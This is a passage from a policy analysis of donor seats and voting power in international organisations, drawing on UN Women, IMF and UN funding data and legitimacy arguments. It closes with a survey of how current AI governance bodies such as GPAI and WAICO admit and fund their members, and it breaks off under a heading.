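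A donor's control depends on who else sits on the fund's committee. A sole donor can negotiate everything directly with the staff, but a donor to a pooled fund has to agree with other donors, UN officials and sometimes recipient governments. The UN office that administers many pooled funds was UN Women's largest source of money in 2025, at $70.8 million. All of that money counts as earmarked, though each donor has given up some control over it.

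Trust funds are also common at the World Bank, where rich countries hold most of the votes, so donors evidently still want separate arrangements even under weighted voting. These arrangements do not always favour donors. Recipient governments have a much larger say at the Pandemic Fund than at the World Bank, which hosts it.

### Withholding dues

The UN has no way to make a large state pay its assessed contributions. A government that wants concessions can pay late or only in part. The UN then runs short of cash, freezes hiring and cuts programmes. This puts pressure on other members to accept the government's demands, and the government can release some of the money in return.

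The United States is openly using its unpaid dues to press for reforms at the UN. In July 2026 it owed $2.04 billion to the UN's regular budget, including $767 million for the current year, and another $1.8 billion for peacekeeping, according to Hendra. In a diplomatic note, it offered to pay a "significant portion" of its 2026 dues if the Secretary-General carried out nine reforms. The Secretary-General had warned in January that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse".

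The pressure seems to have had some effect. In December 2025 the General Assembly approved a regular budget 9 per cent smaller than the previous year's, with 21 per cent fewer posts. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the US delegate praised the "leaner" budget and said his government expected further reforms in the next two budgets. The shortage of cash would probably have forced some cuts even without US pressure.

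Feminist organisations led by the Women's Major Group protested in February 2026 with a statement, *Defend multilateralism, democracy and human rights. Pay up now!* (2026). They accept that the UN needs reform but argue that members should not have to negotiate it under threat of financial collapse. They also note that the United States owed more than 95 per cent of the money missing from the regular budget.

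These arrears are hard to square with the idea that a seat satisfies a large contributor. The United States has a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto there, and it still withholds its dues. The penalty, losing the General Assembly vote once arrears reach two years of dues, is also slow to take effect. Leaving out the current year, the United States was about 1.7 years behind on the regular budget at the 2026 rate. (The official test also counts peacekeeping dues.)

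Very few states can gain influence by withholding their dues. A country on the minimum rate owes about $35,000 toward the UN's 2026 regular budget, and the UN could easily manage without it.

### Founding a rival body

A government can also put its money into a new body with rules it likes better. The Trump administration tried this with the Board of Peace while the United States owed the UN a large amount in unpaid contributions. Some people see the board as a direct threat to the UN, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Challenging primacy of BWIs urgent as threats to UN and multilateralism deepen* (2026). But the board has attracted little money from other donors, so a rival controlled by its founder may have trouble replacing an older body.

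Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded the New Development Bank with equal shares, after years of frustration over their voting power at the IMF and the World Bank. Bretton Woods Project's *Global governance and development* (2026) describes the bank as an attempt to challenge rich countries' dominance while still depending on their money.

This example supports the practical argument better than the Board of Peace does. The older shareholders refused China a share of votes that matched its economy, and it put capital into a bank where it had more say. But China also quadrupled its contributions to the UN's development work between 2014 and 2024, according to the OECD, without holding a reserved donor seat on the Peacebuilding Commission.

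### When a large donor leaves

The United States withdrew from the Peacebuilding Commission and UN Women in January 2026. The financial effect of each withdrawal depends on how the body is funded. The Commission charges no dues, so the United States saves nothing by leaving it and still owes its share of the UN budget.

UN Women depends on voluntary contributions and has more to lose. But the United States was not among its 20 largest sources of money in 2025, the year before the United States withdrew. UN Women's income from contributions had already fallen by 10 per cent that year. ABC News' *At least 1 million women have lost access to aid* reports that the UN is considering merging the agency with its sexual and reproductive health agency, so UN Women may not survive in its present form.

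Losing Germany would hurt UN Women more. Germany gave $23.1 million in core money in 2025, 16 per cent of the total, and holds one of the four seats for top donors. If it left, governments could elect Denmark to the seat, and Denmark would not have to give more than the $10.5 million it already gives. The board would be full again, but the core budget would still be $23.1 million smaller. The donor in eleventh place would also move into the top ten, so qualifying for a seat would become slightly cheaper.

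Giving seats to the highest-ranked donors does not protect a body's funding when many donors cut their spending at once. Germany, Finland, Norway and Switzerland, the four top donors on UN Women's board in 2026, together gave it 14 per cent less in 2025 than in 2024. They could stay near the top of the ranking because others were cutting too. If a seat required a fixed minimum contribution, a donor that gave less than the minimum would lose its claim to one.

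Such cuts are likely to happen at the same time because a few governments provide much of the system's money. The United States, Germany and Britain provided 48 per cent of government funding for the UN's development work in 2023, according to the United Nations (2025). All three reduced their aid in 2025. American aid fell so much that Germany became the world's largest aid donor that year, even though its own aid fell by 17.4 per cent.

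### Have reserved seats raised contributions?

The available figures do not show that reserving seats for large contributors has changed how much states give. The Peacebuilding Commission is a poor test because its ranking counts everything a state pays to the UN system. A government that spends billions on refugees and food aid is unlikely to change its budget for a seat on an advisory body.

UN Women is a better test, since only core contributions to UN Women itself count towards its top-donor seats. But it has had these seats since it was founded, so there are no earlier contributions to compare. The next table shows its funding since then, using UN Women's *Overview of Funding Outlook* (2026) and the annex for 2025.

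| Year | Core | Earmarked | Core share of voluntary money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $124.6 million | $112.3 million | 53% |
| 2015 | $136.1 million | $170.9 million | 44% |
| 2020 | $165.8 million | $373.2 million | 31% |
| 2024 | $153.2 million | $429.9 million | 26% |
| 2025 | $141.1 million | $382.1 million | 27% |

Core contributions to UN Women rose by 23 per cent between 2011 and 2024, but US consumer prices rose by about 40 per cent, so core contributions fell in real terms. Earmarked contributions nearly quadrupled. The seats for the largest contributors did not prevent this shift towards earmarking, but they may have slowed it, since the core share of UN Women's funding is still about twice the average for the UN's development and humanitarian work. The comparison is rough because that average includes large relief agencies, which raise much of their money through emergency appeals.

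The four top donors on the 2026 board gave 63 per cent of their money as core funding in 2025, compared with 33 per cent for the other 12 governments among UN Women's 20 largest sources. Only large core donors can hold the top-donor seats, so the holders would give a lot of core funding even if the seats had no effect.

Britain's contributions suggest that the prospect of a top-donor seat is a weak incentive to give core money. In 2025 Canada was the tenth-largest core donor on UN Women's list, with $4.77 million. Britain gave $4.4 million in core money and $16.6 million in earmarked money, so it could have overtaken Canada by moving less than $400,000 from earmarked to core funding. Reaching the top ten would not have guaranteed Britain a seat, and it may prefer to compete for a regional one. Still, a government that badly wanted a top-donor seat would surely have moved the money.

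The two seats on UN Women's board for contributors outside the OECD's donor committee have not brought in a major new donor. Every government among UN Women's 20 largest funding sources in 2025 belonged to the committee. Across the UN's development work, contributions from states outside the committee fell by 11 per cent between 2014 and 2024, even though China's grew.

Changes in national policy probably affect donors' contributions more than seats do. In February 2025, UN Women's executive director told its Executive Board that more than half of the 20 largest core donors had recently changed their development policies in ways that weakened support for the UN and UN Women, according to the board's *Report on the first regular session 2025* (2025). A proper test of whether seats affect contributions would compare each donor's core contributions before, during and after its term, much as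 Kuziemko and Werker did for American aid to Security Council members.

### Limits on donor influence

A body can limit what donors do with their money whether or not it gives them seats. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) describes three rules proposed by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. Each project should have a minimum number of donors. No donor should provide more than a set share of a programme's budget. The body should also decide in advance which restrictions on donations it will accept. For example, it might let a donor restrict its money to vaccines, but not to coronavirus vaccines made in the donor's own country.

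The first rule is easy to get round on its own. If a project needs three donors, one government can give $9.8 million and persuade two friendly donors to give $100,000 each. A cap on each donor's share prevents this, but it can also reduce a programme's funding. A programme might receive $8 million from one donor and $2 million from all the others. Under a 40 per cent cap, the large donor could give only $1.33 million unless the others gave more, and the programme would shrink from $10 million to $3.33 million. To keep the whole $8 million, the body would have to raise the other donors' total from $2 million to $12 million.

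Graham expects the same trade-off across the UN, where any move back towards core funding will probably reduce total income. A body that adopts strict limits therefore has to decide how much income to give up to keep control of its programmes.

Curl adds that a body should be able to carry out its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution. UN Women is far from meeting this standard, since assessed contributions provided only $11.3 million of its $594.4 million in 2024. Fees and sales can help a little. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, covers about a fifth of its budget from sources such as filing fees and publications, but an agency that gives grants to poor countries has little it can charge for.

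Members can withhold assessed contributions, so Curl also wants penalties for those that do not pay, such as losing votes or services. He would allow flexibility for members in real difficulty. In 2011, during its debt crisis, Greece could not pay its dues to CERN, the European physics laboratory, without cutting off its own research institutes. CERN suspended the payments for a time and kept Greece as a member. A body has to be able to tell such a case from a refusal to pay, and it needs reserves to cover the missing payments.

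The UN has relied mainly on promises. Under the Funding Compact of 2018, governments agreed to give more core and predictable funding in return for more efficient and transparent agencies. The core share of voluntary funding then fell, and in June 2026 the Secretary-General told governments that core funding was still well below the agreed targets (United Nations, *Remarks to the 2026 ECOSOC Operational Activities for Development Segment*, 2026). Hendra proposes a code of conduct for donors and a public league table of which donors keep their commitments. A league table would cost little and would not require the UN to refuse any money, but a government willing to withhold dues it legally owes may not mind a low ranking.

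Agencies would do better to adopt firm limits on earmarking together. If UN Women alone refused a tightly earmarked grant, the donor could offer it to another agency that does similar work, which would have good reason to accept. A common rule would prevent this within the UN, but the governments that earmark most of the money would have to agree to it.

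## Whether paying more justifies a seat

The funding figures do not show that donor seats bring in more money, so the case for them must rest at least partly on fairness. Defenders think states that pay more deserve a larger say, while critics think these seats let rich states buy power over poor ones. Which side is right depends a good deal on what the body does.

### Donors lose the money if a body wastes it

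One argument for donor seats starts from risk:

1. If a body wastes its money, the states that contributed it bear the loss.
2. Those who would bear a loss should have some control over the decisions that could cause it.
3. The largest contributors should therefore have seats on the board.

But recipients can lose more than donors. If a $10 million vaccination programme fails, the donor loses a tiny part of its budget, while children in the recipient country may die. Under the second premise, the recipient therefore has at least as good a claim to a seat as the donor.

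Donors may also use their control for purposes other than preventing waste. In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) found that developing countries with a military alliance with a G7 member received about 80 per cent more from the World Bank's main lending arm and 177 per cent more from the IMF, after allowing for the size of each country's economy and population. They caution that the alliances may not have caused the difference, and the difference is less clear when they compare each country with itself over time.

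Defenders of seats for large contributors can accept that recipients need seats too. At the Inter-American Development Bank, the rules guarantee the region's borrowers just over half of the votes and the United States at least 30 per cent, according to Rapkin and colleagues. The United States therefore has a strong voice but not a majority.

A formula for dividing money can also curb favouritism without removing donors from the board. Druschke and Nievas found no favouritism towards G7 allies at IDA, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, although rich donors have weighted votes there as well. They link this to the formula IDA uses to divide its money. The argument from risk therefore gives donors a reasonable claim to some say over spending, provided that recipients also have a say and that clear rules limit how both can use it.

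### Some states can make decisions happen

The next argument concerns results:

1. Many decisions achieve nothing unless certain states pay for them or carry them out.
2. Those states are more likely to do so if they helped to make the decision.
3. A board that wants results should therefore include them.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give a reason why poor states might agree. They think that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that dominate an institution than from powerful states that act outside it.

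A body that gives seats to the states it cannot do without rewards their power to obstruct it. Other states may learn that threatening to leave gets results. A seat may also fail to secure cooperation. The United States, for example, withholds its UN dues even though it has a veto on the Security Council.

The best argument for giving a large donor a seat is that it can protect the people an institution serves. If a health fund collapses because its main donor left, patients suffer most. A seat that keeps the donor in can therefore be justified for their sake, but only if the donor would have left without it.

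Druschke and Nievas doubt that rich countries need privileges in return for paying more. Nearly every UN member also belongs to the IMF, and rich countries have stayed in the UN even though every member has an equal vote in its General Assembly. But countries can stay in a body and still restrict how it uses their money, as the growth of earmarking shows.

### Recognition encourages giving

Defenders also treat a seat as a reward:

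1. Governments give more when giving brings them status.
2. A seat brings status and costs the body almost nothing.
3. A body that needs money should therefore reserve seats for its largest donors.

The second premise is doubtful, because a seat is more than an honour. Its holder votes on matters that affect everyone else, and other members may have to accept a colleague whose record conflicts with the body's purpose, as happened with Saudi Arabia at UN Women. A body could thank its donors without giving them seats, for example by publishing a ranking or holding a ceremony.

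Seats for top donors can still take little voting power from other members. UN Women's board has 41 members, each with 2.4 per cent of the votes. Without the four seats for top donors, it would have 37, each with 2.7 per cent. A country that receives grants might well accept that loss if the seats brought in more money.

### States are equal in law

Critics of donor seats often begin with the UN Charter, which bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members:

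1. States are equal in law.
2. Equals should have an equal say in the bodies they run together.
3. A state should therefore not gain seats or votes by paying more.

However, the legal equality of states does not settle how a body should distribute votes. States can agree by treaty to unequal votes, as IMF members did. Giving each state one vote also leaves people very unequally represented. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with over 1.4 billion.

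Many governments abuse their own people, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that such a government has no legitimacy to pass on to an international body by consenting to it. If a body needed every state's consent to be legitimate, any tyranny could deny it legitimacy by withholding consent.

The critics' best reply is that poor states seldom consent freely to unequal votes. Buchanan and Keohane themselves point out that a weak democracy can hardly stay out of the World Trade Organization, because it would lose so much. A country that may one day need a loan can hardly stay out of the IMF either. Equal votes also help poor states resist unfair terms. Druschke and Nievas report that the UN cut its minimum contribution from 0.02 per cent of the budget in 1974 to 0.001 per cent in 1998, and they credit the equal votes of small and poor members with making such reforms possible.

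Druschke and Nievas also compare contributions with national taxes. A rich citizen pays more tax than a poor one, but each has one vote. From 1865 to 1911, Sweden gave more votes to people who paid more tax or owned more property, a system few people would defend today. In some municipalities, a single voter had more than half the votes.

The comparison between states and taxpayers has limits. A citizen cannot lawfully refuse to pay tax, but a state can stop making voluntary contributions. Equal votes for citizens would also suggest giving states votes according to population. Rapkin and colleagues report that proposals to do this have failed because the great powers will not hand a majority to more populous countries. Legal equality between states is perhaps best understood as a starting point, so anyone who wants unequal votes has to justify them.

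### Decisions affect people who cannot pay

Another argument against donor seats looks at who lives with the results:

1. People should have a say in decisions that seriously affect their lives.
2. Many international bodies take decisions that affect people in poor countries most.
3. Poor countries should therefore have seats even if they pay little.

Most of the IMF's borrowers are outside the rich world, but Druschke and Nievas calculate that a citizen of a rich country has about 14 times as much voting power there as a citizen of a poorer one.

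It is often hard to say whom a decision affects most. Climate policy affects everyone, and no formula can compare a flooded village with a closed coal mine. A government may also represent the people affected poorly, particularly if they cannot vote it out.

Some bodies have nevertheless found workable ways to divide the seats. The International Coffee Organization, for example, divides its members into exporters and importers, and decisions need the support of both groups. The boundaries between such groups are rough, but the definition of "largest contributor" is rough too, since a body must decide which payments to count and over how many years.

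Buchanan and Keohane respond to the problem of unrepresentative governments by asking international bodies to publish enough information for charities, campaigners and other outsiders to challenge what they do. They do not think a body currently needs the participation of everyone it affects to be legitimate. Publishing information could help people whose own government ignores them, but an informed outsider still cannot vote against a loan condition. Openness therefore works better alongside seats for the affected countries than in place of them.

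### Ability to pay reflects wealth

The last argument applies most directly to top-donor seats:

1. How much a state can give depends mainly on the size of its economy.
2. A large economy does not show that a state is committed to the body's work.
3. Ranking states by the amount they give is therefore a poor way to reward commitment.

Suppose that four states contribute to the same agency.

| State | National income | Income per head | Contribution | Share of income | Rank by amount | Rank by share |
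|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rich state | $2,000 billion | $50,000 | $20 million | 0.001% | 1 | 4 |
| Smaller rich state | $500 billion | $60,000 | $10 million | 0.002% | 2 | 3 |
| Poor state | $20 billion | $1,000 | $1 million | 0.005% | 3 | 2 |
| Tiny island state | $0.2 billion | $10,000 | $20,000 | 0.01% | 4 | 1 |

The poor state gives five times as large a share of its income as the large rich state, but only a twentieth as much money. At UN Women, a donor needed to give $4.77 million to rank tenth among core donors in 2025. If the two states were giving to that agency, the large rich state would be comfortably in the top ten and the poor state far outside it. To reach tenth place, the poor state would have to give 0.024 per cent of its income, 24 times the share the large rich state gives.

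Ranking by share of income would put the poor state ahead of both rich ones. But the island would rank first by paying $20,000, and the large rich state would have to give more than $200 million to overtake it. A minimum contribution of $500,000 would prevent this. The poor state would still qualify, but the island would have to give 0.25 per cent of its income.

Even the same share of national income is a greater sacrifice for a poorer country, because a country with an income of $1,000 per head has much less to spare than one with $50,000. The UN's scale of assessments already allows for this, so a body could rank states by their voluntary contributions as a multiple of their regular UN dues.

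Ranking contributors by the share of GDP they give would favour generous rich states as well as poor ones. According to UN figures for 2019 to 2021, Sweden gave the UN system an average of roughly 0.4 per cent of its GDP and Norway 0.3 per cent, compared with about 0.05 per cent for the United States and 0.01 per cent for China. Of the ten largest donors, Sweden and Norway would gain the most, and both already hold donor seats on the Peacebuilding Commission.

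The Gambia, a poor country, contributes a larger share of its income to the IMF than the United States does, but has far fewer votes. Its quota is worth about 3 per cent of its GDP, compared with less than 0.4 per cent for the United States. However, a quota is closer to a deposit than a gift, so it is weak evidence of commitment.

Druschke and Nievas calculate that 1 per cent of the IMF's votes costs the countries with the poorest fifth of the world's people about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs those with the richest fifth. This ratio needs care because any fixed price is a larger share of a smaller economy. In SDRs, The Gambia pays less than a third as much per vote as the United States because of its basic votes. Druschke and Nievas also find that the poorest group has paid in more capital relative to GDP, which is better evidence of an unequal burden.

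A defender of ranking by amount can answer that $20 million buys twenty times as much vaccine as $1 million, whatever the giver's income. This is true, so the right ranking depends on the purpose of the seat. Share of income is the better measure of commitment, but a poor measure of how much money the donor has at stake or how much the body would lose if the donor left. If a body gave the island a seat instead of the large rich state, it would risk losing $20 million in order to reward a contribution of $20,000.

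### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for judging whether an international institution has the right to make rules and seek compliance with them. They set it lower than full justice, partly because people disagree about what justice requires and partly because the world cannot become more just without working institutions. They also do not require an institution to be democratic in the way a country is, because there is no worldwide political community to make that work.

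| What the institution needs | What this means | How it bears on donor seats |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Democratic states that respect rights continue to agree to it | Most large donors are democracies and will consent to their own privileges |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persist in violating the most basic human rights | Seats seldom decide this |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better | Counts in favour if the seats bring money or cooperation |
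| Integrity | Its conduct matches its own rules and goals | Counts against if donors bend the rules for friends |
| Openness to correction | It gives outsiders good information and can change whom it answers to | Counts against if donors can block any change to their seats |

The better a body does on the three middle tests, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. A body that fails one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are much worse.

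Donor seats do not automatically fail this standard. But Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, and that more accountability of this kind may only preserve its faults. This suggests that the important question is whether anyone other than the donors can challenge the arrangement and get it changed.

UN Women does fairly well on that question. Its top donors hold only a few seats and have no veto in the General Assembly, which wrote the rule. The IMF does worse, because the United States can block changes to the distribution of votes. Buchanan and Keohane also cite research by Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the IMF enforced its own lending standards less strictly for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The Board of Peace does worst, because its chairman has the final say on almost everything.

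The standard sets no limit on the number of donor seats. Buchanan and Keohane accept that respect for basic human rights does not answer the complaint that rich countries unfairly dominate these institutions. They leave the question of what is fair to informed public debate. The chance to take part in that debate is of little use if donors can ignore it for decades, as the IMF's large shareholders largely have.

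Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that the requirements for legitimacy vary with the communities that must accept an institution's authority and with the wider norms of the time. On this view, weighted votes could be legitimate in a bank whose members think of themselves as shareholders but not in a UN agency whose members expect equality. The implications are less clear when the communities disagree, for example when finance ministries accept a bank's voting rules but the people living under its loan conditions do not.

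Buchanan and Keohane allow large benefits to make up for some faults. Rapkin and colleagues put more weight on representation itself, and they discuss proposals that would give the minority more protection without changing the large shareholders' votes. One would set up a committee of directors from debtor countries to audit what the majority does. Another would replace the IMF's informal consensus with recorded votes, so that outsiders could see who supported what.

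### What people and governments believe

Survey experiments can show how the public reacts to different ways of making decisions. Those described here provide only indirect evidence, because none included a direct question about whether a state should get a seat for paying more.

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an online survey of about 5,700 people, which the polling company YouGov ran in late 2016: 1,586 in Germany, 1,393 in the United States, 1,384 in South Africa and 1,358 in the Philippines. Some respondents read a short favourable statement about an international organisation and others read nothing. All then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The survey covered the UN's work on conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF.

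| What the statement described | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.460 |
| Open decisions | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, but the effect of an equal say was the smallest, at about half the size of the ordinary gap in confidence between the Security Council and the IMF. In the separate results for the IMF, where votes are most unequal, an equal say was the only one of the six without a significant effect.

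People may still object to rich states having more votes. The experiment compared a promise of an equal say with no information. People tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good, so respondents who read that the United States has 400 times as many votes as The Gambia might have lost more confidence than those promised an equal say gained. In earlier work cited by Dellmuth and colleagues, Tana Johnson found that organisations are seen as less legitimate when they give a special say to major states such as the United States and Russia.

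South Africa and the Philippines are developing countries, though neither is among the least developed. The survey's main results combine all four countries, so they do not show whether people in poorer countries care more about an equal say. Only about half of South Africans and two-fifths of Filipinos were online at the time, and the survey probably missed many of the poorest people in both countries.

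Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, varied the voting rule itself. They surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States, but no one in a developing country. Respondents read about a system for making climate agreements in which states decided either by consensus or by majority, and decisions took effect either automatically or only after national parliaments ratified them.

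On average, neither majority voting nor having decisions take effect automatically significantly affected how legitimate people thought the system was. Respondents understood that both would give their country less control over climate policy. Among those most interested in international politics, giving the system more authority even made it seem more legitimate.

These results are mildly encouraging for equal votes, since people in two large donor countries did not object much to rules under which other countries could outvote theirs. But the experiment was about climate rules, and taxpayers might react differently if other countries could outvote theirs on how to spend the aid it gives.

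In the experiments in Argentina, China, South Africa and Turkey, better representation of developing countries raised support for taking part in the IMF. This may seem to conflict with Dellmuth and colleagues' weak result for the IMF. The results may differ because people care less about equality in general than about whether countries like their own have a voice. But all four countries are fairly large economies, and people in a country like The Gambia may see things differently. The later *Communication about Authority and Purpose* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) examines how people respond to information about an organisation's powers and aims.

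Governments' actions are probably a better guide to officials' views than surveys are. Most ILO members have ratified the amendment that would abolish its permanent seats, but most of the states holding those seats have not. Creditors and borrowers at the IMF are divided in a similar way. Governments' views on fair seating tend to follow their interests, so neither side's opinion is strong evidence of what is fair.

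### How the answer depends on the body

Donors have the strongest claim to seats in a body that spends their money, especially when the contributions are voluntary grants, the board actually decides how to use them, and recipients have enough seats to stop donors from serving only themselves. The claim is also stronger if the ranking of donors counts only money that the board controls, as UN Women's does. A donor that earmarks its contribution has already chosen how the body will use it, so it has a weaker claim to a seat.

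Critics have a stronger case when the money comes with conditions on how a country governs itself, as it does with IMF loans. The creditors' risk justifies a say in decisions about repayment, but it is much harder to see why it should justify a larger say over a borrower's labour law.

Paying is a poor reason to give a state a seat in a body that makes rules for everyone. Running such a body usually costs little compared with obeying its rules, and those who must obey them bear most of the cost of doing so. If the body cannot work without certain states, it can reserve seats for them based on the ships they own or the reactors they run, rather than on what they contribute. The European Union shows that members can separate payment from votes. According to Druschke and Nievas, its members contribute similar shares of their income, while most laws need the support of 55 per cent of member states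 representing 65 per cent of the population. The case for counting contributions is stronger only if the rules would go unenforced without money that a few states provide voluntarily.

Less is at stake for both sides in a body that only gives advice. No state has to follow the advice, so a few donor seats do little harm, particularly if the board is large and works by consensus. They may do some good if the donors who hold them go on to fund what the board recommends. But advice is useful only if those giving it know the subject, and a large contribution is weak evidence that they do. A country that has rebuilt itself after a war probably has more to teach the Peacebuilding Commission than one that has mainly paid for others to rebuild. However, if the commission's advice starts to determine which countries get money, poorer members have good reason to resist any further seats for donors.

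## Who sits in today's AI governance bodies

Most international bodies that deal with AI only advise, share research or help governments coordinate. None of the bodies described here gives a state a seat or extra votes for paying more. Some governments still have more influence than others, usually because they host the staff, pay for projects, or can test powerful AI models before companies release them.

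| Body | Who belongs | How they get in | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The General Assembly appoints them | UN provides the staff |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Open to every member | UN provides the staff |
| Global Partnership on AI | 46 countries and the EU | Existing members agree by consensus | New members pay €20,000 a year |
| Network of government AI institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Members take part through their institutes | Each government funds its own institute |
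| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories, not yet all members | Signatories ratify; others need the Council's approval | Members' dues, gifts and project income |

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies on 26 August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their terms of reference are in resolution 79/325 (UN General Assembly, 2025, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, in Russian). The panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. They present their yearly reports at the dialogue, which meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 (Pan, 2025, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*).

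Panel members serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General draws up a list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The United States opposed the first list in February 2026, but the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to two. The list included two American and two Chinese experts, the maximum for any country.

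These rules limit the large contributors and give them no privileges. But they only roughly indicate whose experience the panel draws on, because an expert from a poor country may have spent their whole career at a university in a rich one.

Any UN member can speak at the Global Dialogue, but neither UN body can produce binding rules (Magliveras, 2026). At the first session, in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow the gap between countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

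Money could still affect both bodies, because they rely on UN staff and the UN is short of cash, mostly due to unpaid American dues. A large contributor may be unable to stop the Assembly from appointing a panel, but by withholding dues it can still leave the panel with too few staff to support its work.

### What developing countries have asked for

When the Assembly adopted the resolution in 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China. It asked for fair access to AI and for international rules to stop the gap between countries from widening. Pan reports that it also called developing countries' full participation in shaping AI governance essential, and wanted the process to respect sovereignty, fairness and transparency.

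These countries therefore want the technology as well as a say in how governments manage it. The UN's two bodies mainly offer governments a place to speak, but they do not supply computers or train engineers.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a separate $3 billion fund to help developing countries build skills, collect data and get affordable computing power. That is about as much as donors have pledged to the Pandemic Fund since 2022. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the fund.

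Seats would matter more at such a fund than they do on the panel, because the fund's board would decide how to spend contributors' money. Those contributors might include companies. Guterres noted that $3 billion was less than 1 per cent of the yearly revenue of a single technology company. If companies paid a large share, they could make the same case for seats that donor governments make elsewhere, though some would also be selling computing power to the countries the fund was helping.

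### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) promotes responsible AI through research and policy advice. Fifteen members, including India and Mexico, founded it in 2020, and it partnered with the OECD in July 2024. Members take part on an equal footing, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. They all belong to the Plenary, the main working body, which meets twice a year, approves the work programme and decides who may join.

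A new member must pay €20,000 a year, whatever the size of its economy. The fee probably keeps out hardly any states, because even those that pay least towards the UN's regular budget owe more.

The other conditions are harder to meet. A country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI and show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights". It must also be able to nominate experts who know enough to contribute. Finally, every existing member must agree to admit it.

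As a result, most members are rich countries. Only eight of the 46 fell below the World Bank's high-income line in the year to June 2026: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, India, Mexico, Senegal, Serbia and Turkey. Senegal is the only African member and the only least developed country. The requirement to supply experts probably deters other countries more than the dues do, since a government with few AI specialists may not want to lend them to an international working group.

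Countries that host GPAI's centres for experts gain some extra influence. The centres, in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo, help test and expand projects. They have seats on the Council, which gives the partnership its general direction, and on the Steering Group, which prepares proposals for the Plenary. France, Canada and Japan get no extra votes for hosting, but the centres in their countries help decide what the other members discuss. The Steering Group also includes members that choose to take part, which favours governments with officials to spare.

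### The network of government AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Kenya was the only founding member not classed as high-income. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

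Influence here depends much more on expertise and access than on contributions to a common budget. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. An institute without such early access has to work with public models or whatever its partners share. Kenya can join discussions about how to test a model, but it will have fewer test results of its own to report.

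### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and 38 states had signed by November, according to Cao and Sun (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Russia's foreign ministry has published the text of the agreement, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

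According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the agreement, WAICO is meant to widen access to AI, narrow the gap between countries and deal with the technology's risks. It covers only civilian uses. Its tasks include training, joint research, aligning national rules and technical standards, and matching countries that need AI products with countries that can supply them. They do not include inspecting AI companies or licensing their models, so WAICO looks more like a development and trade body than a regulator.

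#### Who has signed

The first 29 countries to sign the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization included ten from Africa and 12 from Asia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* matches those figures. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

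| | WAICO, 37 signatories by the end of July 2026 | GPAI, 46 member countries |
|---|---|---|
| Above the high-income line | 3 (Brunei, Oman, Russia) | 38 |
| African countries | 13 | 1 |
| Least developed countries | At least 11 | 1 |
| United States | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No |

Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia appear on both lists. No G7 or EU member was among WAICO's first 29 signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Seven of the ten BRICS countries had signed by the end of July, but Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates had not.

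Kazakhstan posted the document for public comment before signing. Its stated reasons for joining were access to other countries' experience, help building its own capacity, and a smaller technological gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. The Group of 77 asked for similar things at the UN. WAICO also sets no conditions on human rights or expertise. Any state may apply, and Belarus and Myanmar, which would have trouble getting into GPAI, were among the first to sign.

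#### One vote each

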